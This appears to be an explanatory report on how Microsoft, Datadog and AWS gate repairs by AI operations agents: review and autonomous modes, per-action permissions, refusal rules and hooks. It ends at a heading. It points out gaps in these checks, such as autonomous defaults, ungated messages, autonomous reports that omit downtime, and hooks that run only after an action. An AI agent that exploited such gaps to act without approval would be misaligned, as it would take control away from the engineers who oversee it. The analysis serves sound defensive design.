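# Approval modes in commercial AI operations agents, 2024 to 2026

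## What do AI operations agents do, and when did they begin to make changes?

An AI operations agent is software that uses a large language model to investigate faults in running computer systems, and may also propose or make repairs. Cloud providers and monitoring companies sell these agents to businesses that need to keep their websites, payment systems and internal tools running. The main products in late 2026 are Azure SRE Agent from Microsoft, Bits AI SRE from Datadog, SRE Agent from PagerDuty, and AWS Ops Agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which was called DevOps Agent for most of its history. Datadog is a monitoring company, and PagerDuty is best known for software that alerts engineers when something breaks.

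Site reliability engineering (SRE) began at Google in the early 2000s. It gives the job of keeping a service running to software engineers, who automate as much of it as they can. They take turns on call for about a week at a time, answering alerts at any hour and deciding whether each one is a real incident and how bad it is. Teams grade incidents by severity, typically on a scale from SEV-1, an outage that customers notice at once, to SEV-4 or SEV-5, a defect that can wait for working hours. For kinds of fault they have seen before, teams usually have a runbook, a written or automated procedure such as checking a queue, restarting a service, and calling a particular person if the service doesn't recover.

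### One fault, from alarm to repair

AWS gives a worked example on its developer blog, in which a company runs a service that shortens web links. A visitor's request passes through a content cache and a gateway to a small function, which looks up the full address in a database. An alarm fires when server errors climb.

That first stage, the alert, needed no AI, because monitoring software had long compared measurements with thresholds and paged whoever was on call. The on-call engineer did the rest. They collected evidence from several tools, since a slow response could come from an overloaded database, a slow-starting function, a changed gateway setting or an emptied cache, and each leaves traces in a different place. Then they settled on a root cause, worked out a repair, made it (in many companies after a colleague had reviewed it) and watched the error rate to see whether it had worked.

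In AWS's example, the agent takes over the middle of that sequence. It tests the candidate explanations one after another and finds that the database is rejecting writes because they exceed its capacity. It traces the cause to a code change, released 47 minutes before the trouble began, that sends writes in batches. Less than five minutes after the alarm, the agent posts these findings to the team's chat channel and suggests either letting the database's capacity grow with demand or rolling the change back. The engineer still picks the remedy, applies it and checks the result. The timing is only illustrative, because this is a vendor's demonstration.

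*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a real incident. Somarouthu is a developer on the team behind Kiro, an AI coding tool from AWS, and the team built the agent for its own use. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm fired because one model's responses were stalling partway through. Thirteen and a half minutes later, the ticket contained a diagnosis, supporting evidence and a recommended next step. Two possible causes remained, a production bug and a capacity scaling problem. The on-call engineer read the brief and typed one sentence to choose between escalating the matter and fixing the bug.

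A week earlier, the same agent had matched every error on another model to the record of where the request went, and had traced 96.5% of the errors to two of the isolated groups of servers that handle requests. Somarouthu writes that an engineer could have done this too, but not on a weekend night in the middle of an incident. These agents are appealing because they can do analysis that engineers don't have time for, but this also makes their proposals difficult to judge for whoever has to approve them.

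### Reading and writing

An agent only needs to read data before it makes a proposal, for example by searching logs, listing servers and looking through recent code changes. A write action changes something, such as by restarting a service, rolling back a release, adding capacity or creating a network route. A mistaken query wastes some time and a little money, but a mistaken write can completely take down a service that was only slow.

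Reading also carries risks, since logs may hold customers' data. A post from Microsoft's Ignite 2026 conference, under the company's *azure sre agent* heading, introduces a version of the agent for Azure Container Apps, a service for hosting applications. That version cannot change anything, but it requests the user's approval before it reads.

Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the tool calls by the Kiro team's agent are reads, and the team can put a gate in front of the rest. A high share of reads doesn't by itself make the agent safe, because a repair might take a hundred queries and one restart, and the restart is the part that can do damage.

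The line between reading and making changes is also not always clear. AWS describes the agent in the link-shortener example as posting to chat channels and updating tickets, though it has no part in repairing the database. Both actions make changes in some system. Safety depends on which system the agent changes and how hard the change is to undo.

### Permission and approval

Once an agent can make changes, every product needs rules for which resources the agent can reach and whether it must ask a person first.

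The first is permission, which companies manage through role-based access control. An administrator gives each account, human or software, a role that determines which operations the account can perform on which resources. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the Reader role lets an account view resources, and the Contributor role lets it change them as well. The cloud platform refuses any request that falls outside the account's role.

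The second mode is approval. The product holds a proposal (one specific write action) until an approver, a person whose role permits this, approves it.

A customer can set an agent's approval mode separately from its level of access. Microsoft's *Create and use an Azure SRE Agent (preview)*, documentation from 2025, describes a review mode, in which the agent waits for approval before it changes anything, and an autonomous mode, in which it doesn't wait. Either mode can have reader or contributor access. An autonomous agent with reader access therefore changes nothing. An agent in review mode with contributor access already has permission to make changes, and on this description only the approval step stops it. A third mode, read-only, also came with contributor access to a few services, because the agent needed it to see their configuration.

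The same split applies to the connections to AWS and Google Cloud that Microsoft announced at Ignite 2026. Microsoft explains that each cloud's access rules determine what the agent can reach there, while run modes and approval policies add control over what it may do and when it has to ask for approval. Choosing the "Write when needed" setting for Google Cloud gives the agent no new rights. An administrator has to grant those separately in Google Cloud.

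It helps to distinguish permission limits from approvals because they fail in different ways. A permission limit works even when nobody is watching, provided someone made it strict enough beforehand. An approval is about as reliable as the attention of the person who gives it, and that person may have just woken up.

### From advice to action

In 2024 the cloud providers' AI tools for operations were mostly chat assistants, such as Amazon Q Developer and Microsoft's Copilot in Azure, which answered an engineer's questions about a system. AWS also describes teams with a more improvised setup, in which an on-call engineer wakes up, gives an AI coding tool access to the logs and asks it to investigate. In both cases, a person had to start the work.

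Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent could already make changes during its preview in 2025, rather than starting with advice alone. The preview was open to customers on an allow list and hosted in a single region, Sweden Central. In the preview documentation, Microsoft states that "any agent action taken on your behalf requires your approval", but a few paragraphs later it describes an autonomous mode that requires none. The setup instructions tell the customer to choose review mode, so the first statement may describe the setting that Microsoft expected people to use. Microsoft made the agent generally available in March 2026, with options ranging from recommended actions to automated responses within limits that customers define.

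Datadog made its agent generally available in December 2025 to investigate incidents. According to the launch text, carried by the trade site APMdigest as *Datadog Launches Bits AI SRE Agent*, the agent analyses runbooks and monitoring data when an alert fires, checks its own hypotheses and sends a conclusion to the team's collaboration tools before the on-call responders have logged in. Datadog had by then tested it in more than 2,000 customer environments. The launch text describes no repairs by the agent; engineers receive the cause and act on it themselves.

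AWS is the clearest and best-documented case of a move from advice to action. AWS (2025) opened the preview of DevOps Agent on 2 December 2025 and promised in its launch post that the agent would identify probable root causes and recommend mitigations. AWS (2026) announced the general release on 31 March 2026, and an article for AWS support customers gives the same date. The entry in AWS's *Document history* is for 30 March, but 31 March is the better date to use because it is the date of the public announcement.

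At that stage the agent still could not change a customer's AWS account. On 23 June AWS created *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), a ready-made set of permissions for what it calls "operator-approved mutations". Customers could not use the feature that needed these permissions until two months later. From 27 July, the agent showed its proposals in the same view as its findings when an alarm triggered an investigation, and an engineer could review and refine each proposal before applying it.

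The change came on 25 August 2026, when AWS's *What's new* introduced "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read-only actions were on by default, but customers had to enable actions that create or modify resources.

AWS had allowed read-write connections to GitHub, where many companies keep their code, since 20 May. An agent may therefore have been able to alter code before the first changes to customers' AWS accounts on 25 August.

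Three days after the release, a user published a test of it, *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026). Takayama had been following the agent's permission updates and notes that all the earlier ones had extended only what it could read. For the test, Takayama broke a demonstration system in two ways. Takayama first deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and drew up a plan, but the product blocked the repair because the operation was missing from AWS's list of supported actions. The second fault was in the network route through which the system reached the internet. This time the agent asked for approval, Takayama pressed the button, and the agent added the route. Takayama found the new route in the console and saw that the application had recovered.

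That run covered every stage from investigation to check, and a person took part in two of them, the approval and the final look at the console. The feature worked as AWS described, including its refusal of the first repair, which an approver's consent alone would not have released, but two staged faults can't show how reliable it is.

AWS has since expanded what the agent can do. On 20 November it published guidance on further directed actions in outside services, including GitHub, ServiceNow and PagerDuty. On 2 December it documented mitigation plans, which the agent runs one stage at a time in chat. A plan can include manual steps for a person to complete, and the user can stop it or roll back its changes. The AWS document history uses the product's old name on 19 November and its new name, Ops Agent, on 2 December, so AWS probably renamed it between those dates.

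The agent now also takes part in the last stage. According to AWS's current feature page, it checks whether each action is safe before running it and confirms afterwards that the problem is gone. AWS still requires approval for these repairs, promising that "nothing runs until you approve." Microsoft has offered customers a setting without that step since the preview.

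## What changes when an agent moves from review to autonomous mode?

When an agent moves from review to autonomous mode, it no longer waits for approval before making a change. It investigates the same way beforehand. Its permissions also stay the same, so it can still end up waiting for someone.

Microsoft and Datadog document their modes in the most detail. AWS offers no autonomous mode for repairs.

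### Azure SRE Agent's modes

During the 2025 preview, customers chose one of three modes for the whole agent: read-only, review or autonomous. Microsoft has since removed read-only mode, and customers now choose between the other two for each incident response plan and each scheduled task. A response plan covers incidents selected by, for example, severity or words in the title, and determines how the agent handles them. A scheduled task is a recurring job, such as a daily health check. The same agent can therefore restart a test server without approval but wait for approval in production, if the customer has written separate plans for the two.

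Customers who want an agent that only monitors now restrict it mostly through permissions. The agent works through a managed identity, an account that Azure creates for it. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two permission levels for that account. Reader allows diagnosis, and Privileged also lets the agent change resources of the types it finds in the resource groups the customer selects. Even a Reader-level agent can close alerts and update monitoring settings, because Azure always gives it a role that allows both. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* still recommends a ReadOnly mode for agents that only monitor, although Microsoft's list of run modes no longer includes one.

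In review mode, the agent posts a proposed action with Approve and Deny buttons, and runs it only if a user with the SRE Agent Administrator role approves. When the preview opened to all customers, Jain (2025) wrote in *Expanding the Public Preview of the Azure SRE Agent* that organisations could assign people a read-only or an approver role. Under the current rule, a company that wants its on-call engineers to approve a restart at night must give each of them the administrator role.

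In autonomous mode, the agent carries out the repair and then reports what it did. Microsoft defines this as making changes independently "with the required permissions", so what the agent can change still depends on the permissions it has.

### How modes and permissions combine

What the agent does next depends on its mode, on whether its own account has the necessary rights, and on whether the action reads or writes. In March 2026, Microsoft listed all eight combinations:

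| Action | Does the agent's account have permission? | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Yes | Reads at once | Reads at once |
| Read | No | Asks a user for temporary access | Asks a user for temporary access |
| Write | Yes | Asks for consent, then acts | Acts at once |
| Write | No | Asks for consent, then for temporary access | Asks a user for temporary access |

The agent carries out a write action on its own only when it is in autonomous mode and already has permission. In the other three combinations of mode and permission, someone has to click a button first.

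By June 2026, Microsoft had removed two rows from its table of write actions, one for review mode without permission and one for autonomous mode with permission. Both remaining rows end in a prompt, so an administrator who read only that table would conclude that every write action involves a person. The omission looks like an editing mistake, because Microsoft explains earlier on the same page that autonomous mode acts immediately. The October 2026 version of Microsoft's *Run Modes* has no such tables and refers readers to separate documentation on permissions.

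Temporary access works through Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow. The agent first tries the command with its own account. If Azure denies access, the agent displays a message saying so, and the button changes from "Approve action" to "Grant permissions". An administrator who clicks it lets the agent rerun the command with their credentials. The result shows who authorised it. If the administrator also lacks the necessary rights, the command fails. Either way, the agent then returns to its own account. Only administrators with a work or school account can grant this access. Standard users see the message, but their buttons don't work.

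The same procedure applies when nobody is chatting with the agent. If an autonomous response plan calls for a repair and Microsoft's agent has only Reader access, the agent requests an administrator's authorisation and waits for it, even though the customer chose autonomous mode.

The on-behalf-of flow also lets an administrator click once to allow an action beyond the agent's own permissions, as long as the administrator has the rights to perform it. If a company's administrators have broad rights, Reader access therefore works more like an extra approval step than a hard limit.

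### Which mode a customer gets by default

A new agent's global mode is Review. Microsoft describes the global mode as a fallback for response plans and scheduled tasks that have no mode of their own. But both default to Autonomous, so a customer who accepts every default will see Review on the agent's settings page while its response plans run in autonomous mode. The fallback presumably still governs chats that a user starts, since they belong to no plan or task.

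In March 2026, the month of the general release, Microsoft listed Review as the default mode for response plans. The global mode was then a ceiling, so while it was set to Review, no plan or task could use any other mode. This conflicted with the Autonomous default for scheduled tasks, and with Microsoft's remark that most teams kept the global mode at Review while making a few trusted triggers autonomous. By June, the global mode had become a fallback and response plans defaulted to Autonomous. The change removed the contradiction, but administrators also lost a single setting that could hold every plan in review mode.

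Part of the limit on scheduled tasks' autonomy remained in October. A standard user who creates a scheduled task through the API, the interface that other software uses, can't give it more autonomy than the agent's global mode allows, but an administrator can. This rule prevents someone who has no right to approve a restart from setting up a task that performs restarts without approval. The check applies only when the task is created, and the task keeps its own mode from then on. If an administrator later changes the global mode to Review, existing autonomous tasks therefore remain autonomous.

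The form for creating a response plan labels autonomous mode "Autonomous (Default)". Clicking the information icon beside it opens an acknowledgment that, according to Microsoft, covers the agent's boundaries, the limitations of AI models, the customer's responsibility for restricting access and reviewing outcomes, and liability terms. A customer who doesn't click the icon could miss this information. In its setup guide for a first test with non-production alerts, Microsoft tells users to select Review so that proposed actions need approval. It also recommends Review for production incidents, so a production plan left on the default setting doesn't follow Microsoft's recommendation.

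In October 2025, Jain told customers that by default the agent "never executes write actions on Azure resources without explicit human approval", and in the same paragraph offered full automation to teams that wanted it. But under the defaults Microsoft has listed since June 2026, an agent with write permission makes repairs without asking when its response plan uses the default mode.

Jain's statement is still roughly true of an agent whose default settings the customer hasn't changed, though for a different reason. Microsoft gives agents Reader access by default, so a repair needs an administrator's authorisation whatever the mode. Because this protection comes from the permission level, it disappears if the customer grants write access without changing the response plan. Granting write access is an obvious step for anyone who wants the agent to make repairs. In August 2026, engineers at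 Microsoft still described a production boundary in which "every mutation requires human approval", which doesn't match the documented defaults.

### What the approval buttons leave out

In review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for Azure infrastructure operations. Microsoft lists these as Azure command-line commands, operations through Azure Resource Manager (the service that handles changes to Azure resources) and commands for Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines. The agent still sends emails, posts to Teams and queries outside data sources without asking for approval, guided by its own reasoning and the instructions in the response plan.

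Microsoft didn't mention this exception in March, when it wrote only that the agent asks for approval before executing a fix. Customers can add checks on emails and messages through hooks and tool access policies, but a tool access policy can also exempt a tool from approval in review mode.

These ungated actions can affect a repair. In an example from Microsoft, PagerDuty raises an alert at 3:47 a.m. about high memory use on a production service. The agent, in review mode, acknowledges the incident, investigates it and proposes a restart. The user has to approve the restart, although Microsoft introduces the example as one in which the agent handles everything while the user sleeps. Acknowledging an incident in PagerDuty normally stops it from escalating to the next person on the list. If the escalation stops and nobody sees the proposal, the service keeps running out of memory.

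### Datadog's three modes

Datadog's agent, Bits, works in two stages. Bits Investigation looks for the root cause of a fault, and Bits Remediation helps engineers act on it. Datadog's *Bits Remediation* sets out three modes for infrastructure actions, such as rolling back a release or rebooting a server.

With **manual recommendations**, Bits writes a command but makes no changes itself. The engineer copies the command into their own terminal, where they can edit it before running it. The command works only if the engineer has the necessary access.

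With **one-click actions**, the engineer clicks Approve beside a suggested action and Bits carries it out. The button appears in the investigation, and a company can also have it appear in Slack. A Datadog screenshot shows a repair that makes the same change on four production clusters, with a separate Approve button for each. An engineer could try the repair on one cluster and watch the result before approving the rest, or click all four in a row.

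With **autonomous remediation**, Bits acts without waiting for approval. It records every action in its Action History log and also posts each one to Slack if the company has configured a channel for notifications. A company without a channel has to rely on someone checking the log.

Datadog's customers write guardrails, rules that determine whether Bits may take a particular action on a particular resource and whether it needs approval first. Microsoft's customers instead use a response plan to put a whole class of incidents into autonomous mode. During a single incident, Bits might restart one service on its own and then wait for approval to roll back another. In Azure SRE Agent, both actions would follow the response plan's mode unless the customer had added further controls.

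*Remediate issues autonomously with Bits Infrastructure Operations*, by Hsiao, Kalish and Vaidyanathan, illustrates this with a related Datadog product that is also in preview. A team lets Bits raise a checkout service's memory limit by itself in staging, a copy of the system for testing, but requires approval for the same change in production. When a repair needs approval, Bits first investigates, prepares a plan and ranks the waiting issues by business impact. An authorised user then sees the suspected cause next to the proposed fix.

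Autonomous remediation is very new. On 21 November 2026, Datadog's *Bits Remediation* page listed only manual recommendations and one-click actions, and customers had to request access to the one-click actions because they were all in preview. By 27 November, Datadog had removed the preview label from one-click actions on Kubernetes, but not on AWS, and had added a preview of autonomous remediation, which lets Bits repair infrastructure without being asked.

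Datadog's Bits drafts Slack messages, incident descriptions and Jira tickets from its findings, and the engineer reviews and runs each one. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent takes much the same kinds of action without showing its approval buttons, even in review mode.

Code changes follow a separate process. When the cause is in the code and the customer has set up Datadog's coding tool, Bits drafts a fix automatically. By default, the engineer then creates a pull request, which is a request to add the change to the codebase, and merges it after review. Customers can let Bits create the pull request, but Datadog still describes merging as the engineer's step. Drafting a fix without permission carries little risk because a draft doesn't affect the running system.

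### One restart in every mode

Microsoft's prod-api example is useful for comparing the modes. Memory use on the service has been climbing since 1:30 a.m. and has reached 94%. The agent finds no recent releases, and its stored notes show that a restart resolved a similar problem on 15 January 2026. It decides the service needs a restart.

In the read-only mode of 2025, the agent would have reported this and recommended the restart, and an engineer would have carried it out in the Azure portal.

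In review mode, an agent with write permission posts the recommendation with the evidence underneath. If an administrator clicks Approve, the agent restarts the service from its own account, finds that memory use has fallen to 42%, and reports the incident as resolved. If the administrator clicks Deny, the service keeps running as it was and someone has to find another remedy.

In review mode, an agent with only Reader access needs two approvals from the administrator to perform a restart. The administrator first approves the restart, but Azure denies the agent's attempt, so the administrator then has to let the agent use their credentials.

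In autonomous mode with write permission, the agent restarts the service immediately and the engineer finds out from a message. Microsoft gives a shorter restart example that shows what a person would read in each mode. The review mode proposal includes a warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. The autonomous mode report covers the slowness, the restart and the return to normal memory use, but not the downtime. Someone who reads only the report might never learn that the restart briefly interrupted the service.

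In autonomous mode with Reader access, prod-api stays slow until an administrator responds.

Acting at once may prevent a crash overnight, because the service's memory use is at 94% and climbing. But the evidence suggests that the January restart didn't solve the problem. A gradual rise in memory use with no recent release is typical of a memory leak, a bug in which a program fails to free memory it has finished with. A restart frees the memory but leaves the bug in place. An approver could notice this and ask for a proper fix. In autonomous mode, the agent could restart the service every few weeks and correctly report success each time. A tired approver might also miss the problem, particularly when the proposal presents the earlier restart as a reason to approve another one.

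Suppose the same service runs on Kubernetes and the company uses Datadog. Datadog lists restarts of Kubernetes deployments among the repairs that Bits can run. With a manual recommendation, the engineer copies the restart command from the investigation and runs it. With a one-click action, the engineer clicks Approve, perhaps in Slack on a phone, and Bits restarts the service. The one-click action works only if a guardrail covers restarts of that service.

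Bits can restart a service autonomously only if the company is in the preview programme and has a guardrail that allows this action on that service without approval. It records the restart in Action History. If the guardrail requires approval, Bits waits for someone to approve the restart with a click. If prod-api ran directly on an AWS virtual machine, the nearest equivalent would be to reboot the machine, and even the one-click version of that action was still in preview in late November.

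The two products also differ in how they check the result. Azure SRE Agent measures memory use again after the restart, as part of the same run. Datadog instructs the engineer to click Verify Resolution. If they click too soon, Bits may show "Not resolved yet" because the period it examines still includes errors from before the repair. The engineer then waits for the monitor to recover and checks again. Datadog gives no separate procedure for autonomous repairs, so after an overnight restart, this check may have to wait until someone opens the investigation.

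## How do per-action permissions limit what an approval can release?

An approver may misjudge a repair, especially late at night, so it matters how much one approval can change. AWS, Microsoft and Datadog all limit this with per-action rules that work alongside the agent's mode. AWS gives its agent rights to one approved operation at a time. Microsoft's customers can allow individual tools, ban them, or require the agent to ask before using them. Datadog's customers specify which actions Bits may take on which resources.

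### How AWS grants rights for a single operation

AWS's agent can change things in an AWS account only after an administrator gives it an action role in that account and then turns on agent actions in the settings. Accounts have no action role by default, and the setting has no effect in accounts without one. A company can therefore let the agent investigate both its test and production accounts but give it an action role only in the test account.

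In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. AWS describes the action role's permissions as a ceiling, because the agent can never do more in the account than the role allows. Customers can write these permissions themselves or use AWS's ready-made policy. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, let AWS create the role and found the ready-made policy attached to it.

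The ready-made AWS policy lets the agent perform any operation on any resource in the account, except for nine groups of operations that mostly deal with identities, credentials, account settings and sharing between accounts. Permission policies usually list what an account may do instead. AWS still allows eight operations from the excluded groups, such as listing the account's roles, and these only retrieve or decode information.

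A policy written this way also covers services that AWS launches in future, unless AWS adds them to the exclusions. AWS maintains the policy and can change it without any action from the customer. AWS last changed it on 19 August 2026, six days before releasing directed actions.

Takayama found this grant rather broad, given how careful AWS had been about what the agent could read. For reading, AWS keeps a list of permissions the agent may use, and the customer has to add any extra ones to the agent's role. On 5 August, AWS extended that list to include everything in its standard read-only policy and a few other operations, such as decrypting data.

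The broad role is less worrying than it looks, because the agent never works with all of its permissions at once. An approved change goes through these steps:

1. An engineer asks the agent, in chat, to carry out a repair.
2. The agent prepares a call to AWS, and the product pauses that call and asks the engineer to approve it.
3. If the engineer approves, AWS issues temporary credentials for the action role, along with a session policy, a further set of permissions that applies only to those credentials.
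4. The agent makes the call, and AWS allows it only if the role and the session policy both permit it.

The session policy covers only the operation and resources that the engineer approved. The agent can perform an operation only if both the role and the session policy permit it. If the policy permits a single operation, the agent can perform no others, however many the role permits.

A narrow role limits what an approval can release. If a customer writes a role that allows the agent to add network routes but not to restart servers, a restart will fail even after someone approves it, because approval adds no permissions to the role.

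AWS also keeps a list of supported operations, and the agent can build session policies only from that list. Neither the approver nor the customer's administrator can add operations to the list.

### Why one repair ran and another didn't

Takayama staged two faults from a demonstration that AWS publishes for its agent, and they show the difference between the role and AWS's list of supported operations. To repair the deleted firewall rule, the agent needed `authorize_security_group_ingress`, an operation that lets traffic in through a firewall. The ready-made policy allowed this operation, but AWS's list didn't include it.

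The agent needed `CreateRoute` to repair the missing network route. The session policy, which Takayama looked up in the AWS console, included `CreateRoute` but not the firewall operation, so only the route repair ran after approval.

Takayama could therefore have read the role's permissions and wrongly concluded that the agent could make both repairs. Before relying on the agent for a particular repair, an engineer needs to check AWS's list as well or try the repair on a test system.

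The agent had also written a mitigation plan that included a step it couldn't perform. An engineer could still use the plan and restore the firewall rule by hand, but someone expecting a one-click repair would discover during an incident that the agent couldn't complete it.

Takayama doesn't explain why AWS left the firewall operation out. AWS may have excluded it deliberately, because opening a firewall can expose a database to attackers, or may not have added it yet. The test took place in the week of the release, and AWS may have changed the list since.

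If AWS adds operations to its list, an agent with the ready-made policy will be able to do more even if the customer changes nothing. The agent's role already allows almost everything, so AWS's list is the effective limit. A customer who wants to decide on each new operation can write a role that names the permitted ones.

### What the approver's click is tied to

AWS ties each approval to a specific tool call. Its technical reference for approval decisions, *API ApprovalAction*, includes a field that identifies the paused call awaiting approval. If the agent has two calls waiting, this field lets the service match the engineer's decision to the right one.

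The pause and the session policy protect against somewhat different mistakes. Suppose an engineer approves a route that sends internet traffic through a particular gateway. The session policy restricts the agent to adding routes to the approved route table. AWS's description of the policy mentions only operations and resources, so the policy might also allow an incorrect route in the same table. The paused call contains the actual route, so tying the approval to that call matters too.

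Neither mechanism checks whether the repair is a good idea. If the agent proposes a route to the wrong gateway and the engineer approves it, the session policy will permit exactly that route, and the system's traffic may go to the wrong place. The damage is limited to what that operation can do to that resource, which can be considerable if the resource is important.

Before the engineer decides whether to approve a change, AWS now has the agent show the exact operation, the target resource and the steps for undoing it. In the route example, the engineer could compare the proposed gateway with the one the system used before the fault.

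The protection also depends on AWS's agent service asking for approval and attaching the correct session policy. AWS's permission system compares the call with the role and the session policy, but nothing in AWS's description suggests that it separately checks whether a person clicked Approve. A customer who wants a limit that doesn't rely on the agent service has to put it in the role.

Anyone writing a role by hand for AWS's agent has to include three specific permissions in the role's trust policy, which states who may take it on. Without those permissions, an engineer could approve a repair and then see it fail because the agent couldn't obtain credentials. On 14 October, AWS published a template that includes all three, so that directed actions "no longer fail at credential time". The template also adds conditions that guard against a "confused deputy", a trusted service that misuses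 its access because of someone else's request.

### Operations that AWS refuses even after approval

AWS also has rules that prohibit some operations entirely. It calls them guardrails, but they differ from Datadog's feature of the same name. According to the AWS guide that Takayama quotes, "Operator approval does not override them." The agent declines requests for these operations, explains why and, where possible, tells the engineer how to do the work by hand.

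The agent won't delete resources such as servers, storage buckets, databases or functions. AWS wants a person to delete them with their own credentials. Many mistaken changes can be reversed, but deleting a database may permanently destroy data.

The agent also won't change permissions boundaries, which cap what a role can do, whatever its other permissions allow. A company might put one on the agent's action role so that nobody accidentally gives the agent too much access. AWS reasons that the agent shouldn't be able to alter a control meant to restrict it.

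Under the third restriction, AWS refuses any operation in which the agent passes a role to another service, such as starting a server with a role attached or creating a function that runs under one. Programs on a server can use the permissions of its attached role, so an agent that could attach roles might start a server with more rights than the agent has.

These refusals overlap with the ready-made policy, which already excludes passing roles and operations on permissions boundaries. For those actions, the refusals mainly affect customers who write broader roles of their own. But the ready-made policy allows deletion in most services, so customers who use it depend on AWS's supported list and refusals to block a deletion that has been approved.

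The following table shows how the rules combine for an agent with the ready-made policy:

| Operation the engineer approves | Does the role allow it? | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a network route | Yes | Runs | AWS supports it, and no refusal applies |
| Add a firewall rule that lets traffic in | Yes | Blocked in August 2026 | Missing from AWS's supported list |
| Delete a server | Yes | Refused | AWS doesn't let the agent delete resources |
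| Start a server with a role attached | No | Refused | The agent may not pass roles |

The ban on deletion may make some repairs harder to undo, because the natural way to reverse the creation of a resource is to delete it. AWS's examples of refused deletions don't include small items such as routes, so the agent may be able to remove those when a user rolls back a mitigation plan. But if a plan creates a larger resource, such as a database table, an engineer may have to delete it by hand.

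The refusals also don't cover every serious mistake. An approved change that sends traffic to the wrong place, for example, can cause an outage without deleting any resources. The ban on deletion protects against one kind of damage that is especially hard to repair.

### Code and outside services

An agent could also change a system by writing and running code. AWS's agent can do this during investigations, in an isolated sandbox. AWS limits the sandbox's calls to read-only operations, so a script can't modify or delete the customer's AWS resources. The agent can use code to analyse a fault, but has to request approval through directed actions to repair one.

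AWS's role and session policy limit what the agent can do only within AWS. In GitHub or PagerDuty, the agent's rights depend on the connection the customer has set up. Since September, for example, a customer can create and own the GitHub app through which the agent connects, and choose between read-only and read-write access. In November, AWS added guidance on the permissions each provider's connection needs for the expanded directed actions.

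Customers can define what the agent may do for each account and each tool. AWS's guide to directed actions also covers classifying tools, presumably to separate those that only read from those that make changes. Misclassifying a tool could trigger an unnecessary approval request or omit a needed one.

AWS also organises the agent's work into Agent Spaces, each with its own tools and access. Since December, companies have been able to link these spaces so that several teams can investigate one incident. According to AWS, each team keeps its own access boundaries, and a link authorises only the actions needed for coordination. A team that links its space to a production team's space therefore shouldn't gain the production team's rights to make repairs.

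A separate feature, access profiles, lets companies assign AWS roles to the people and groups who use the agent's web app. This helps a company decide who can use the agent and for what. Access profiles don't change the limits on an approved action, so even a senior engineer can't approve a deletion.

### Azure's tool access policies

Microsoft leaves more of these decisions to the customer. In Azure SRE Agent, a customer can write tool access policies, which are rules for the tools the agent uses to query systems, run commands or contact other services. Each rule allows a tool, denies it, or makes the agent ask first. Microsoft's examples include denying all delete commands, allowing monitoring queries without approval, and asking before deployments.

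The rules apply however the customer added the tool. Without any policies, the approval buttons in review mode cover only Azure infrastructure operations. A company that wants the agent to ask before sending an email can add an Ask rule for the email tool.

Microsoft's rules exist at three levels, or scopes:

| Scope | Who can set rules | Possible rules | What the rules cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Administrators | Allow, Ask, Deny | Every custom agent and conversation |
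| Custom agent | Administrators and authors | Allow | Every conversation with one custom agent |
| Thread | Any user | Allow | One conversation |

A custom agent is a version of the agent that a customer builds for a particular job, such as diagnosing database faults. A thread is a single conversation with the agent.

Only administrators can ban a tool or require the agent to ask before using it, and these rules apply globally. Rules for a single custom agent or conversation can only give the agent more freedom. A team that wants its database agent to ask before every restart therefore can't add an Ask rule for that agent alone. It needs either a global rule from an administrator, which also affects the other custom agents, or a different control such as a hook.

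This arrangement makes sense for routine work. An engineer investigating a slow service may need to run the same monitoring query twenty times, and approving each run would waste time without making the system safer. An Allow rule for that conversation removes the interruptions without affecting anyone else.

This approach is less clearly suited to changes. Under Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, an engineer with the Standard User role can ask the agent to fix a configuration problem, but only an administrator can approve the action. Users with the Author role, who build custom agents, can't approve actions either. But both roles can add Allow rules at their own scopes. The value of the administrator's approval therefore depends on which rule takes precedence when a global rule conflicts with a narrower one.

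A global Deny rule presumably takes precedence over any narrower Allow rule. Otherwise any user could lift an administrator's ban for one conversation, and restricting Deny rules to administrators would make little sense. It is less clear whether a narrower Allow rule can override a global Ask rule, because Microsoft might intend Ask as a firm requirement or as a default that people can relax for a specific task. The difference matters a great deal for a production restart, so administrators should confirm the order of precedence before relying on an Ask rule.

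Companies can also limit this problem through roles, which Microsoft assigns separately for each agent. Someone can be an administrator for a test agent and a reader for the production agent. This lets developers experiment freely with the test agent while a few people control the production agent, but the company then has to maintain two sets of rules and settings.

The rules don't change what the agent's account can do in Azure, and an account with write access keeps that access between approvals. AWS creates temporary credentials for each approved operation, but Microsoft's agent normally carries out an approved repair with its own account's standing rights.

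### Checking Azure's actions with hooks

Hooks are checks that customers add at points in the agent's work, such as before or after it uses a tool. In a demonstration, Microsoft applies three hooks to a custom agent that diagnoses faults in a PostgreSQL database. Stale connections have built up in the database, causing new requests to wait or fail, and the right repair is to restart the server.

Microsoft's first hook is a quality gate that runs when the agent is about to finish its response. It checks that the response is structured and based on evidence before the user sees it. This could help an approver, who would otherwise have to ask the agent why it wanted to restart the database. The gate can't guarantee that the agent is right, because the conclusion of a well-organised answer can be wrong even when the measurements it cites are real.

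Another hook blocks dangerous commands by using an allowlist, which permits only the operations that the customer considers safe. For a repair agent, this is usually more cautious than listing dangerous commands, since nobody can think of every harmful command in advance. If the customer leaves a useful command off the allowlist, the agent fails to make a repair and someone has to step in, but if they leave a harmful command off a list of banned ones, the agent might run it.

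Microsoft calls this a PostToolUse hook, which suggests that it runs after the agent has used a tool. A check that runs after a restart can stop the agent from taking further steps, but it can't prevent the restart. Customers who use a hook to prevent changes should therefore test it with a harmless command and confirm that the command never runs.

The demonstration's remaining hook records every tool call across all the customer's agents, without restricting any of them. Together, the three hooks show how a customer can control a single kind of repair quite closely. But the customer has to set up these controls, and their effectiveness depends on the rules they contain. Microsoft built this example to demonstrate the feature, so it offers no evidence of how often hooks catch mistakes in practice.

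If a customer configures no tool access policies, the agent follows its run modes and the settings of its connectors, which link it to outside services. How the agent acts then depends on the choices described earlier, including whether a response plan is in review or autonomous mode.

### Datadog's guardrails

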